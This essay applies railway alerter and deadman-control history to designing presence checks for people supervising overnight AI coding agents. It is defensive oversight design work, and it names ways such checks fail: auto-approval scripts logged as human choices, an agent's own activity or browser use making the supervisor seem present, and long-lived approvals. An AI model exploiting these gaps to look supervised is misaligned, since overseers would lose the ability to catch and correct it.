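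A separate rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Automated monitoring* (1999), covers passenger trains. It requires an alerter or a deadman control wherever the line has no cab signals, automatic train control or automatic train stop, and newer locomotives must have an alerter. The railway sets the timing based on its maximum speed and what its signals can do, with no fixed formula, and must document its reasons. If the device fails during a trip, either a second person who knows the signals and can apply the emergency brake must ride in the cab, or the driver must stay in constant communication with another crew member until the next terminal.

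Two features of this rule would suit AI agents. First, a presence check matters most where no other system would stop a mistake, so an agent that can't delete a database needs less watching than one that can. Second, when the check breaks, work can continue only with a substitute. An agent whose notifications have stopped reaching the supervisor should similarly continue only if something else replaces them.

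### How much an agent does between checks

For an agent, the equivalent of distance is the number of actions it takes while nobody can step in. In the worst case, the supervisor answers a check and falls asleep immediately afterwards. The agent keeps working until the next check, and then for as long as the system waits for an answer. The number of actions is therefore:

unsupervised exposure = action rate × (check interval + response window)

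The agent in the overnight run takes 300 actions an hour, or five a minute. If the system checks for the supervisor every 10 minutes and waits 2 minutes for a response, the agent can take up to 60 actions unsupervised over 12 minutes. One action in a hundred is irreversible, so the expected number among those 60 is 0.6. If irreversible actions are evenly spaced, there is a 60 per cent chance that one falls in that period.

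| Check interval | Response window | Checks in 8 hours | Unsupervised actions | Irreversible actions among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 minute | 240 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 48 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 16 | 175 | 1.75 |
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 8 | 325 | 3.25 |

These are worst cases. A supervisor who falls asleep at a random moment does so, on average, halfway between two checks. With the 10-minute interval, the agent then takes about 35 actions before the system reacts. The formula also assumes that anyone who answers a check is engaged, but some train drivers have reset alerters in their sleep.

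Checking more often is an inefficient way to guard against irreversible actions. To reduce the expected number from 0.6 to 0.1, the interval and the window together would have to last only 2 minutes, and the supervisor would have to answer more than 240 checks a night. Making irreversible actions wait for a decision works much better. If the software recognises 86 per cent of them, as the language model that Yan tested did with the tools it should have blocked, the expected number falls to about 0.08 with no extra checks. The presence check then mainly guards against the irreversible actions the software misses and against long stretches of useless work.

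An agent can also pause while it waits for the answer, which a train can't do without braking. It then takes no actions during the response window, which reduces the exposure from 60 actions to 50. Pausing delays the agent by up to 2 minutes at each check, though a supervisor who is at their desk will usually answer sooner.

The interval should also depend on how fast the agent works. If the agent starts delegating tasks to copies of itself and the total rises from 300 to 1,200 actions an hour, a 10-minute interval allows 200 actions instead of 50. Following the railways' example, a designer could fix the number of actions between checks and let the time vary. For 50 actions, the interval in minutes is 3,000 divided by the hourly rate, which gives 10 minutes at 300 actions an hour and 2.5 minutes at 1,200. A slow agent also needs a maximum interval, like the railways' 120 seconds, because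 an agent that takes ten actions an hour would otherwise run for five hours without a check.

### What should happen when nobody answers

If the driver doesn't respond in time, the train brakes automatically. This penalty brake is normally less abrupt than an emergency stop, which can derail a long freight train. When a monitor doesn't respond in time, an agent's designer has more choices than a railway does, and the best one depends on what the agent is doing at that moment.

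Halting at once limits the damage if the agent is already doing something wrong. But it is dangerous when a task is in a state worse than both its beginning and its end, as when customer records are halfway between two databases. An agent replacing a password may have cancelled the old one but not yet given the new one to the programs that need it. An agent updating a website may have taken the site offline. If the agent halts at that point, customers are locked out until someone wakes up to fix it.

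Letting the agent finish its current step avoids this, if the designer has defined the steps well. Databases use a suitable unit, the transaction, which is a group of changes that take effect either all together or not at all. Other work needs similar boundaries, and a time limit, because a step could otherwise last all night. An even safer design checks for a supervisor just before any step that the agent can't safely interrupt, and starts the step only if the supervisor answers, so that the timer won't run out halfway through.

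The agent could also continue with reversible actions only and hold the irreversible ones until morning. But it might misunderstand the task early on and work for six hours on top of the mistake. Someone could undo all of it, but the company would still lose the night's work and pay for the computing. Capping how many actions the agent may take, or how much money it may spend, without a response would limit that loss.

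Finally, the system can call a second person, as ships' systems do. When a ship is on autopilot, the officer on watch has to respond to a flashing light every 3 to 12 minutes. If the officer doesn't respond within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge, and after another 15 seconds it sounds in the captain's quarters. The captain is already on board, but a software company would have to pay someone to be on call. That person would also need the authority to stop the agent and enough information to judge what it is doing. Making that judgment may take much longer than the response window, so the agent should already be in a safe state when the call goes out.

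For the overnight run, a reasonable default is for the agent to finish any step that is unsafe to interrupt, hold every irreversible action, and continue reversible work up to a fixed limit. If the held actions can't wait until morning, the system calls the second person. A supervisor who plans to go to bed should be able to choose this arrangement at the start of the night instead of having to miss a 2 a.m. check to trigger it.

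### What agent products do now

Coding agents differ widely in what they do when the user doesn't respond. Google's Jules writes a plan and asks the user to approve it before starting. But if the user navigates away, a timer eventually approves the plan, "so there is no need to babysit", according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. Because Jules works on a copy of the user's code in a virtual machine, a bad plan will often waste only time.

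A second agent now checks the plans that no person has to approve. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this check reduced the rate of failed tasks by 9.5 per cent. A failed task isn't necessarily a harmful one, so the result is better evidence that the check improves quality than that it improves safety.

Anthropic's Claude Code can treat silence as refusal. Its "dontAsk" mode never prompts and denies any call that would need a person's approval. In auto mode, repeated blocks bring back the permission prompts. Approving one prompted action then resets the count of blocks, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a user's guide on a personal blog, so a single careless click is enough to reset it. According to the independent guide *Auto Mode*, a company's own checking script can also return "defer", which pauses an unattended session at that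 action until someone resumes it. This comes closest to holding an irreversible action until morning.

Refusing a request by default when the user doesn't respond can remove a safeguard. In the coding tool Cursor, an agent must ask the user before switching modes, and the request expires after 15 seconds. If the user is looking at another window and misses it, the software tells the agent that the user rejected the switch. A user complained about this in the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, because the agent had asked to switch to planning before doing the work. The 15-second limit is also about half of what a German train driver gets, even though a Cursor user has good reason to be doing something else.

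Each of these timers starts only when the agent makes a request or the software blocks it, so none of them is a presence check in the railway sense. An agent that never needs permission can work all night without starting one. A designer who wants a regular check, with a fixed limit on unsupervised actions, will probably have to add it.

### Why people disable automatic stops

A device that interrupts people's work, or threatens to stop it, gives them a reason to get rid of it. Canadian railways learned this long before software companies did. On 8 February 1986, a Canadian National freight train passed a stop signal near Hinton, Alberta, and ran into a passenger train. The collision killed 23 people and injured 71. Neither train braked, although each was visible from the other for some seconds.

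The leading locomotive of the freight train had only a deadman pedal. Foisy (1986) found in *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision* that drivers routinely defeated these pedals by putting a weight on them. The employees, the unions, the company's managers and the regulator all knew about this, and none had stopped it. Either a weight or the foot of a driver who was asleep or had collapsed could have held the pedal down and kept the train going, and Foisy's main findings do not settle which it was. The driver had slept for at most three and a half hours before the shift and was in poor health.

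The company already had a device that was much harder to defeat. Its "reset safety control", a kind of alerter, required the driver to touch one of six controls or press a button at regular intervals. The train's second locomotive had one, but it could not help from there. By agreement with the drivers' union, the company put locomotives with more comfortable cabs in front, whichever safety device they had. Foisy concluded that the train would have been far more likely to stop with the better device in the lead locomotive, and called the pace of installation "inexplicably slow".

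The conductor, at the back of the train, was also supposed to radio the front as the train approached signals, and to apply the emergency brake if nobody answered. The conductor did not reach anyone by radio and did not brake. Like the driver, the conductor was short of sleep, and Foisy described a workplace where rules had become "background" and ritual. A backup who has the same hours and habits as the first person may fail at the same time.

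The Hinton collision supports the objection in the case of the deadman pedal, but it also shows how a better design can answer it. The pedal required constant effort from every driver, even the alert ones, and a weight could hold it down for the whole trip. An alerter requires little extra effort from a driver who is working the controls, so there is less to gain by defeating it. On a quiet line, it still requires a lot. Before the collision, the freight train climbed at about 20 miles an hour for an hour and forty minutes, and the crew had almost nothing to do. Under the present American timing, a driver who touched nothing would have had about 50 alarms in that time.

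The timer on an agent's presence check should restart when the supervisor does real work, such as opening a changed file, answering a question or correcting the plan. Mouse movements shouldn't count, because cheap gadgets can produce them while the supervisor is away. Actions the agent can perform itself shouldn't count either, because an agent that can use the supervisor's browser might answer the check meant for the supervisor.

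How annoying the device is also depends on what happens after a false alarm. If a supervisor who is awake misses 2 per cent of checks because they are making coffee or on the phone, 48 checks a night will produce about one unnecessary stop. The supervisor will switch the check off within a week if that stop loses hours of work, but may put up with it if the agent can resume where it left off.

Railways also test for disabled devices. Before a locomotive leads a train out of its first terminal, American crews must let the alerter's timer run out and confirm that the penalty brake comes on. The Federal Railroad Administration has cited many railways for running locomotives whose alerters did not work, even before the law required every such locomotive to have one. An agent's supervisor could do the same at the start of a run by leaving one check unanswered while the agent does something harmless,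 and confirming that the agent stops.

Some people will switch the checks off anyway, so a few limits should work without the checks. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code's "deny" rules still block an action when the user has bypassed the permission prompts. A company can use these rules to block the most harmful actions, even if the supervisor is asleep or has turned off every alarm.

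## How drivers satisfied presence checks without paying attention

An alerter can fail to stop a train even if nobody has tampered with it. In several American collisions, the driver or other equipment in the cab kept resetting a working alerter until the train hit another train. Locomotive event recorders log control movements to the second, so investigators could often reconstruct what the driver did between alarms.

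### Collisions despite alerters

A Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) working group analysed five years of train collisions and reported in 2006 that a lack of alertness had probably contributed to nearly 30 per cent of them. About 70 per cent of the locomotives in those collisions had alerters, according to the NTSB's report on Red Oak.

That second figure doesn't show that alerters are useless, because it also depends on how many trains had one. If trains with alerters made up 70 per cent of the traffic, they had these collisions at the same rate as trains without. At 90 per cent, their rate was only about a quarter as high, and at 50 per cent it was more than twice as high. The share of locomotives with alerters varied a great deal between fleets. In 2005, it was about 43 per cent for Canadian National's American locomotives, according to the NTSB's report on the Anding collision.

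Alerters rarely stop trains. One large freight railway counted four penalty brake applications from unanswered alarms in the first half of 2006. Oman and Liu, MIT researchers cited by the NTSB, extrapolated this to several dozen a year nationwide. The number may be low because few drivers become completely unresponsive, or because many respond while barely awake. The count fits both explanations equally well, so a designer can't take a low number of missed checks as proof that supervisors are alert.

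British figures suggest that sleep and collapse are a small part of the problem. *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway* (Mok, 2024) cites an industry finding that alertness and attention played a part in 49 per cent of cases where a train passed a stop signal. Drivers who were asleep or incapacitated accounted for another 4 per cent. That second figure may be so low partly because British trains must have a deadman control or vigilance device.

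Accident reports can't fill this gap. They can show how a presence check fails, but they are weaker evidence of how often it fails, because there is no accident to investigate when an alerter wakes a driver in time.

### Working the controls while falling asleep

Early on 9 August 1990, a freight train at Sugar Valley, Georgia, ran past the stop signal at the end of a siding and hit another train almost head-on. The driver had been awake for more than 17 hours. The NTSB concluded that the driver could have cancelled an alarm while asleep, "by a simple reflex action".

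The NTSB relied on sleep researcher Donald Tepas's explanation that a sleeping person can tell sounds and lights apart and make a simple response to a familiar one. The agency said the alerter's warning light flickered for about 10 seconds before the whistle sounded, and was bright enough in a dark cab to notice through closed eyelids. The driver might therefore have reset the device in response to the light, before the whistle could wake anyone.

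The explanation is plausible, but the Sugar Valley collision is weak evidence for it. The timer ran for 60 seconds after the driver's last throttle change, and the trains collided only a few seconds after it would have run out. The driver also braked about nine seconds before the impact, so the alarm may never have started. The investigators acknowledged that the driver might have been distracted instead of asleep.

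Investigators had more recorder data for the collision at Macdona, Texas, in June 2004. Before dawn, a Union Pacific freight train was approaching a siding that another train was entering. The driver crossed two roads without sounding the horn, slowed to 22 miles an hour for no clear reason, and then sped up to 46 past a signal that meant "be ready to stop". As the train drew alongside the siding, the driver gave three short blasts on the horn and then lowered the throttle one notch, but did not dim the headlight when the two trains met or react to the stop signal. The trains collided at about 44 miles an hour, and a punctured tank car released about 60 tons of chlorine.

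The horn and throttle movements kept the alerter from sounding. Investigators thought the driver had probably had one or more microsleeps, which last a few seconds, before falling more deeply asleep. They explained that using the controls and resetting the alerter are so practised that they take little thought, while working out what a signal requires takes much more. A person falling asleep can lose the ability to interpret signals while still being able to use the controls and reset the alerter.

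Letting ordinary work restart the timer is still better than making an alert person press a button every few minutes, but Macdona shows its limits. Some of a supervisor's ordinary work, such as switching between sessions or accepting a routine edit, is as practised as a driver's throttle movements, and a very tired person could probably do it without following what the agent was doing.

### Three alarms at Red Oak

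The collision at Red Oak, Iowa, on 17 April 2011 is the best-documented case of a driver repeatedly resetting an alerter without regaining control of the train. A coal train was climbing a gentle slope towards a standing maintenance train, on a stretch where only the crew's judgement could prevent a collision. After about two minutes without activity, the alerter would flash a light for five seconds, then sound a horn that grew louder.

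| Time | Event | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 6:42:56 | First alarm. The driver pressed reset after the horn began, and moved the throttle 3 seconds later. | 16 |
| 6:48:11 | Second alarm. The driver again pressed reset after the horn began, and next moved the throttle 37 seconds later. | 13 |
| 6:53:02 | Third alarm. The driver pressed reset after the horn began, then moved the throttle down two notches within 3 seconds. | 17 to 18 |
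| About 6:54:20 | The standing train came into view. | 20 |
| 6:55:05 | Collision. Nobody had braked. | 23 |

The driver did not touch the controls in the last 1 minute 53 seconds. The standing train was visible for about 43 of those seconds, long enough to slow the coal train and perhaps to stop it. The conductor could also have braked but did nothing. The NTSB concluded that both had fallen asleep, and compared the alerter to a "snooze alarm". It thought the driver most likely never reacted to the light because only the horn was loud enough to wake a sleeping person. The driver then woke for long enough to silence the alarm but not to take charge of the train.

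Yet the log as a whole looks like the record of a driver at work. In the last 15 minutes, the driver changed the throttle 11 times, spread sand on the rails for grip and held the train at a steady 11 or 12 miles an hour for part of the climb. Even the last two throttle changes were reasonable, since the train was coming over the top of the hill and gaining speed. Those changes also restarted the alerter's timer, so it stayed silent the whole time the crew could have seen the other train.

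The NTSB had earlier been more hopeful about repeated alarms. Its investigators at Anding doubted that a driver could keep resetting frequent alarms without becoming more aware. They were describing what an alerter would have done, since neither of the leading locomotives had one. The NTSB listed the missing alerter as a contributing factor in the accident because it might have made the crew more attentive.

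The evidence from Red Oak weakens that view but doesn't refute it. The alarms there came about five minutes apart, so the driver had time to fall asleep again between them, and more frequent alarms might have worked better. The driver probably became more aware after each alarm, since throttle changes followed two of them within seconds. The Anding investigators had assumed that greater awareness would be enough, but at Red Oak it lasted a few seconds and did not extend to the track ahead.

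### Operating the pedal half asleep

A driver using the German Sifa device has to release a pedal or button at least every 30 seconds or so, much more often than the alarms would have come at Anding. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device*, Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977) reported that drivers develop a spontaneous rhythm that lets them operate the device correctly even when their vigilance is low.

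For *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (1983), Peter, Fuchs and colleagues interviewed about 50 drivers, who said that operating the device became instinctive within days and "second nature" within months. Some described drivers who had their eyes closed or were snoring but still released the pedal several times before the horn sounded. The researchers also watched drivers at work. Most released the pedal in a steady rhythm, usually every 10 to 20 seconds, and kept doing so while concentrating on something else. A driver who releases the pedal every 15 seconds does so 1,920 times in an eight-hour shift and never sees the warning light.

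The team then put people in a dark, silent room with a Sifa pedal and recorded their brain activity. One person's recording showed long periods of drowsiness and light sleep, during which the person kept releasing the pedal at intervals well under 20 seconds and no warning came on. A brief burst of waking activity appeared shortly before a release and faded afterwards. The same burst appeared when the horn interrupted light sleep. Peter and colleagues suggested that trained people learn to rouse themselves in time with the device, just enough to operate it.

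These were sample recordings, and the researchers had not yet measured how often this happens. They had designed the room to make people sleepy, and their subjects kept their eyes closed and had no train to drive, so a driver in a cab may behave differently. But in a separate experiment, people driving cars at night on monotonous roads, including some with no Sifa training, also operated a simulated Sifa satisfactorily while their driving got worse.

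The Sifa research is stronger evidence than Red Oak against relying on repetition to keep someone awake. It shows that people can respond several times a minute while lightly asleep, at least when the response is always the same and comes at regular intervals. It may also explain the throttle changes at Red Oak, since a brief arousal could last a few seconds longer than the button press. This is a guess, because nobody recorded the Red Oak driver's brain activity.

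### Detecting habitual approval

The equivalent fault in an agent's supervisor is habitual approval, which means answering every prompt without considering it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were presumably awake, but they caught less as a session went on. In such cases the presence check correctly shows that someone is there, but it is a mistake to treat the answers as evidence of engagement.

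A designer can look for the habit of answering without reading by comparing response times with the length of the prompts. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a 20-word prompt takes 5 seconds and a 200-word prompt takes 50. A supervisor who answers both in 2 seconds has not read the longer one. Experienced people recognise familiar commands at a glance, so the comparison is more informative for prompts they haven't seen before. The check is also easy to defeat, because supervisors will learn to wait before clicking if managers punish quick answers.

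The sequence of warnings at Red Oak suggests another test. If a presence check starts with a silent notice on the screen and adds a sound after 30 seconds, the system can record whether the supervisor answered before or after the sound. A supervisor who suddenly starts responding only after the sound may be asleep or just in another room, but in either case was not watching the agent. Without that record, the log would show only that the check was answered.

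The most useful evidence of attention is what the person does between checks. At Macdona, the driver failed to sound the horn at two crossings, a sign of trouble that the alerter did not measure. After Red Oak, the NTSB suggested that railways could eventually compare horn use with a map of crossings to find inattentive drivers. An engaged supervisor of an AI agent would normally do something at similar moments in a run, such as when the agent asks a question, a test fails, or the agent abandons its planned approach.

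Suppose the supervisor of the overnight run answers all 48 presence checks. The night also includes 16 of these moments, eight in each half, and the supervisor reacts to seven of the first eight but only one of the last eight. The supervisor has a perfect score on the presence checks despite having largely stopped following the work in the second half of the night. In those four hours, the agent takes about 1,200 actions, 12 of them irreversible. A smaller difference than seven to one could easily be chance on a single night, so the designer would need to combine several nights before drawing a conclusion.

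### When the horn reset the alerter

At 2:28 a.m. on 17 August 2014, a southbound Union Pacific freight train passed a stop signal at Hoxie, Arkansas, and collided with a northbound one. Both crew members on the southbound train died. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains*, they had fallen asleep, and an automatic horn sequencer had "negated" the alerter that should have detected this.

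American trains have to sound two long blasts, a short one and another long one at public road crossings. The driver can press a switch, often a foot pedal, to start a horn sequencer, which sounds the pattern until the driver turns it off. Using the horn normally restarts the alerter's timer, because a person has to move the handle. On this type of locomotive, every blast from the sequencer also restarted the timer, although the driver had pressed the switch only once.

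The FRA's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) reconstructs the last few minutes. The driver switched on the sequencer nearly five minutes before the collision and left it running for 4 minutes 6 seconds. During that time, the driver changed the throttle once and did not respond to a signal warning of the stop ahead. Without the sequencer's resets, the alerter could have sounded during two periods and, if nobody responded, stopped the train. The driver switched off the sequencer 44 seconds, and more than half a mile, before the impact. The alerter's timer was set to 53 seconds at that speed, so it could not have sounded in time.

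Some of this is inference, because the crash destroyed the leading locomotive's recorder. Investigators worked from a trailing locomotive and tested another of the same series. They could not rule out that the driver was also resetting the alerter by hand. The FRA would not say that an alarm would have prevented the collision, and Red Oak is a good reason for its caution.

Christopher Hart, then the acting chairman of the NTSB, said that the alerters had responded to automatic signals as though a person had produced them, according to the blog Metroforensics (2015). Nobody had tampered with the alerter; the manufacturer had wired a series of 40 locomotives this way more than 20 years earlier. Union Pacific modified the locomotives, and the FRA advised every freight railway to check for any other system that could reset an alerter without direct action by the driver.

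The usual test at the start of a trip would not have revealed the fault, because the alerter failed only when the sequencer was running. A crew that let the timer run out with the horn silent would have seen the brakes come on as they should. To find the fault, testers had to run the alerter and the sequencer together.

Agent supervision can fail in the same way without anyone intending it. A company may write a script that approves harmless requests, such as running the tests, and later widen it until it approves nearly everything. If the log records these approvals under the supervisor's name, they look like a person's decisions. The agent's activity can also be mistaken for the supervisor's. A system might treat a session as attended whenever its "last active" time is recent, even though the agent's output updates that time. An agent that posts comments or saves files from the supervisor's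 account could also make the supervisor seem present.

To find such faults, the supervisor can leave the room during a harmless run with every script and integration switched on. In the overnight run, the system checks every 10 minutes and waits 2 minutes for an answer, so it should react within 12 minutes, or 60 actions. If the agent is still working normally after 15 minutes, something other than the supervisor is answering. The test needs to cover everything the agent does in a real overnight run, because a fault may appear only when the agent uses a browser, for example, or delegates work to other agents. It also helps to log which device or program produced each answer, so that an investigator can find the source of a false answer without repeating the whole run.

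### When the driver's body held the control

Deadman controls have a simpler weakness. An unconscious driver's weight may keep a pedal down, as the Waterfall accident suggests, and a driver who loses awareness may also keep hold of a hand control. In November 2016, a tram overturned near Sandilands Junction in Croydon, south London, killing seven passengers. The driver had lost awareness as the tram approached a sharp curve, but was still pressing down on the combined power and brake controller, so the safety device did not act. According to Mok, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch noted that most of the world's trams and trains had no device that could reliably detect a loss of awareness. Mok also cites an April 2003 derailment at Apeldoorn in the Netherlands, in which a deadman's handle did not stop the train after the driver had a microsleep.

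A control that the driver has to hold, like the one at Sandilands, detects when the driver lets go, but people don't always let go when they nod off for a few seconds. Mok calls the device's design defective, though it may be fairer to say that its designers chose to detect letting go rather than sleep.

For an agent's supervisor, the equivalent of a held pedal is any sign of presence or consent that lasts until someone cancels it. An unlocked screen, an open session or a green dot beside someone's name can remain after the person stops paying attention. So can a standing instruction to stop asking for approval of a certain kind of command, which still applies after the supervisor falls asleep or the agent moves on to a task the supervisor never considered.

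The way to test this is to measure how long each of these signs would last if the supervisor collapsed at the desk. If a chat program marks someone as away after 10 minutes, an agent working at 300 actions an hour takes 50 actions before the status changes. If the supervisor gave an approval in the first hour and it lasts for the whole session, it covers another 2,100 actions, about 21 of them irreversible. Permission to read files or run tests can reasonably last all night, but permission for anything irreversible should expire after a single use, or at least when the agent starts a new task.

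## Making a check that requires thought or measures alertness

If people can answer an alerter half asleep, a designer can make the check require more thought or measure the person's alertness instead. Railway researchers have tried both. An American effort to build a harder alerter ended without a product, and the cameras and glasses tested more recently lost track of drivers too often for a railway to rely on them. A check that requires thought is much easier to build for an agent's supervisor than for a train driver, because the supervisor works at a desk with a full log of the agent's actions.

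### The alerter that never reached the market

After the collision at Sugar Valley, the NTSB wanted an alerter that a driver could not reset by reflex. Its *Safety Recommendation* (1991) explains that older devices had interrupted drivers or got in their way, and that drivers had often tampered with them. The newer model at Sugar Valley was less of a nuisance, but a driver could reset it just by touching the windscreen wiper switch. The NTSB urged the industry to research an alerter that required "cognitive responses". In its formal recommendation to the FRA (R-91-26), it was vaguer and asked the agency only to "explore the parameters of an optimum alerter system".

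The FRA awarded two contracts for proposals and later approved money for a prototype, but the contractor withdrew because it saw no market for the device. Railways were expecting positive train separation, the part of PTC that keeps trains apart, and the FRA believed its public support for that technology had discouraged buyers, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007). In August 1997 the FRA asked the NTSB to close the recommendation, arguing that its work on fatigue and train separation addressed the underlying problems. The NTSB closed it that November as "unacceptable action", replying that train separation would not be common enough to replace a better alerter "for the foreseeable future", according to its *Safety Recommendation* (1999). The NTSB was right, as the railways did not finish installing PTC for more than twenty years.

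The 1999 letter followed another collision in which a driver had probably fallen asleep. In it, the NTSB made a firmer request, R-99-53, that the FRA require a "cognitive alerter system that cannot be reset by reflex action" on every locomotive running without positive train separation. The FRA pointed to its new rule for passenger trains, which did not cover freight or require a cognitive alerter. In August 2002 the NTSB closed R-99-53 too, after concluding that no such device existed.

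The NTSB had also made the request directly to Union Pacific. The railway answered that the alerters it was installing were already "cognitive", although "the level of cognition is not optimal", and that nobody sold more sophisticated ones. The NTSB accepted this in 2001. In 2007 the NTSB wrote that drivers could reset every alerter then in use by reflex or by moving the controls.

The FRA could hardly require a device that nobody sold, and companies had little reason to develop one without a requirement. An employer who wants a harder check for an agent's supervisor doesn't face this problem, because a programmer can write one in a few days.

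### Offering several ways to reset

The Federal Railroad Administration had to develop the alerter proposals itself because its advisory working group did not reach a consensus. In the 2012 rule, the agency settled for several ways to reset the alerter, to discourage reflex responses.

Giving drivers several ways to reset an alerter doesn't make them use more than one. The alerters on BNSF's locomotives already accepted the throttle, horn, bell and one of the brakes as well as a reset button, according to the NTSB, but at Red Oak the driver pressed the button all three times. Each extra control also adds a way to reset the timer by accident, as with the wiper switch. The rule therefore does little to achieve what the NTSB asked for in 1991.

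An alerter could require the driver to use a different control at each alarm, shown on its display, such as the bell for one alarm and the horn for the next. The driver would then have to read the display, but would still not have to look at the track.

### What the experiments found

*Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* (Dattel, Popkin and Pollard, 2002) compared an ordinary locomotive alerter with a simple mental task. Four university students did monotonous watching tasks for four or eight hours, once by day and once by night, with the alerter in one session and the mental task in the other. The researchers measured reaction times and PERCLOS (the percentage of time a person's eyes are closed), a common measure of drowsiness. Compared with the alerter, the mental task kept the students' eyes closed less during the night sessions and made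 their reactions faster during the day sessions.

This is encouraging, but only four students took part. Each used one device by day and the other by night, so the night-time comparison was between different people, and one unusually sleepy student could have produced the difference. The experiment also tested whether the mental task kept people alert, which doesn't address the NTSB's worry that someone who had already dozed off could still respond.

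Spring, Mcintosh and Baysari (2009), in *Counteracting the negative effects of high levels of train automation on driver vigilance*, planned a comparison closer to the job of supervising an agent. In their earlier simulator experiment, students supervising a train on autopilot had been slower to start emergency braking than students driving by hand. They now planned to interrupt autopilot supervisors 60 times in a 70-minute journey. With one device, supervisors would press a single button when they heard a tone. With the other, they would press one of nine numbered buttons to answer a maths question about upcoming speed signs and signals. They predict that the prompts will improve vigilance, but the paper describes only the design and the theory behind it, so it is not evidence that either device works.

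Drivers have to look at the signs and signals to answer the maths questions, and that feature is worth copying. But the questions come far too often for an agent's supervisor. At one every 70 seconds, the overnight run would include about 411 questions, which would take almost three and a half hours to answer at 30 seconds each.

Medical evidence also suggests that the difficulty of the question matters. The forum thread *One year later (sleep thread)* quotes Oman and Liu's 2007 assessment of alerters, which describes patients with excessive daytime sleepiness who carry on with familiar activities while barely aware of them. Their answers to simple questions can seem normal, but they fail when a question needs a complex answer. If the same is true of tired drivers and supervisors, an easy question may be little better than a button at checking whether they are alert.

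Alarms may also lose their effect on people who are fully awake, through habituation, a weakening response to a repeated event. Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs*, looked for habituation in nine drivers, who each spent four to six hours on a simulated 300-mile freight route. The first driver's session was a trial run, which left eight to analyse.

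If drivers were getting used to the alerter, they should have answered it more and more slowly, until an unfamiliar sound restored their attention and made the next answer faster. The researchers played new tones along the route and compared the answers before and after each one. The average time across 288 answers was 3.66 seconds. The last answer before a new tone took 3.52 seconds on average, and the first one after it took 3.75 seconds. Habituation would have produced the opposite result, but the difference is small and could easily be chance.

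The experiment was unlikely to find habituation even if drivers do experience it at work. A laptop in the simulator played 10 to 13 unplanned reminder tones per session, and drivers responded to many of them as if they were part of the test. They may never have had a quiet stretch long enough to get used to the alerter. The route and some of the rules were unfamiliar, researchers were watching, and two drivers said they had been more attentive than on a normal day. The alerter also began with a silent five-second countdown on the screen. If the researchers timed responses from the start of that countdown, as their description suggests, drivers usually responded before any alarm sounded.

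Response time is a doubtful measure of alertness, because a fast response can itself be a habit. Ozdemir and colleagues cite a 2004 study of Italian railways by Pasquini, Rizzo and Save, in which many experienced drivers kept a finger on the acknowledgement button so that they could silence each warning as soon as it sounded, often without looking at the display that explained it.

### Asking what the agent is doing

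The log of an agent's actions can supply both the questions and the correct answers. A good question would be "Which of these four tables did the agent change most recently?", followed by four tables that all exist in the database. The right answer differs each time, and the supervisor can find it only by following the work or opening the transcript. A yes-or-no question such as "Is the agent still working on the customer database?" would be worse, because when the answer has been yes all night, the supervisor can click without looking.

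The software should take the correct answer from the record of what the agent did, not from the agent's own summary. Otherwise, a supervisor who noticed that the summary was wrong would fail the check. Questions should also come at irregular times, since people using the German Sifa device seem to have learned to rouse themselves in time with it.

A supervisor who clicks at random will be right a quarter of the time. Suppose the system responds to a wrong answer with a second question, and pauses the agent if that answer is wrong too. A supervisor clicking at random then triggers a pause at 56 per cent of checks, and has an 81 per cent chance of triggering one within two checks. A supervisor who is following the work and answers nine in ten questions correctly triggers a pause at 1 per cent of checks. With eight checks a night, that is about one unnecessary pause every 13 nights.

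These questions take time, so they should not replace every presence check. If each takes 45 seconds, answering one at all 48 of the overnight run's checks would take the supervisor 36 minutes. Asking one at a random point in each hour would take 6 minutes, and the other 40 checks could remain a button press that shows someone is there. As with the presence check, real work such as correcting the agent's plan can replace the next question.

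A question can also distract the supervisor from something more important. In the habituation pilot, drivers missed 9 of the 68 new tones the researchers had asked them to acknowledge, mostly while they were sounding the horn, taking down instructions or doing other work. They were right to put that work first. An agent's supervisor should not get a question while reviewing an irreversible action. If one does arrive then, the system should not treat a late answer as a sign that the supervisor is asleep.

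A right answer to even a good question shows only that the supervisor was awake enough to find a fact, though that is more than a button press shows. Someone can know which table the agent changed without realising that it was the wrong table. Supervisors may also learn to open the transcript, find the one fact they need and close it again, like Bainbridge's plant operators with their logs. Some will paste the question into another AI system. The railway experiments are too small to show how much the questions would improve supervision, so a company should try them on a few people before relying on them.

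### Cameras and eye-tracking glasses

A sensor can monitor a driver without interrupting, and several carmakers already use cameras to check that drivers are looking at the road. *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives* (Dunn, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two such devices on nine passenger train drivers in a full-size simulator. The researchers wanted the drivers to become bored and tired, so the route had two legs of about two hours each, in simulated darkness with no station stops. A single camera above the controls recorded all nine drivers, and five also wore eye-tracking glasses.

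The camera tracked most drivers' heads well for about 95 per cent of the session. But it could lose drivers for long periods when they stood up, leaned back or moved around the cab. The longest gap was almost four and a half minutes, in which the agent in the overnight run would take 22 actions. The researchers pointed out that drivers move more as they tire, to stay awake, so the camera is likely to fail when the railway most needs it. It also cannot distinguish a driver who has stepped out of view from one who has collapsed.

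Movement in the cab was a known difficulty for eye-closure cameras. *Quantitative Assessment of Locomotive Cab Environment and Engineer Head Movement*, by Aboukhalil, Oman and colleagues, had already reported measurements from eight passenger trips to guide people designing them. Dunn and colleagues suggest using several cameras, but this might make the system too expensive for most railways.

Tracking the eyes was harder than tracking the head. The camera's pupil data were poor for more than half of every driver's session, so its estimates of where drivers were looking were unreliable. The camera recorded 64 periods of more than 10 seconds in which a driver did not seem to be looking at the track, but only 5 in which a driver's eyes were closed for that long. The longest apparent lapse lasted more than two and a half minutes. The researchers suspected that poor tracking had produced many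 of these events, but some may have been real, since several drivers said they had struggled to stay focused.

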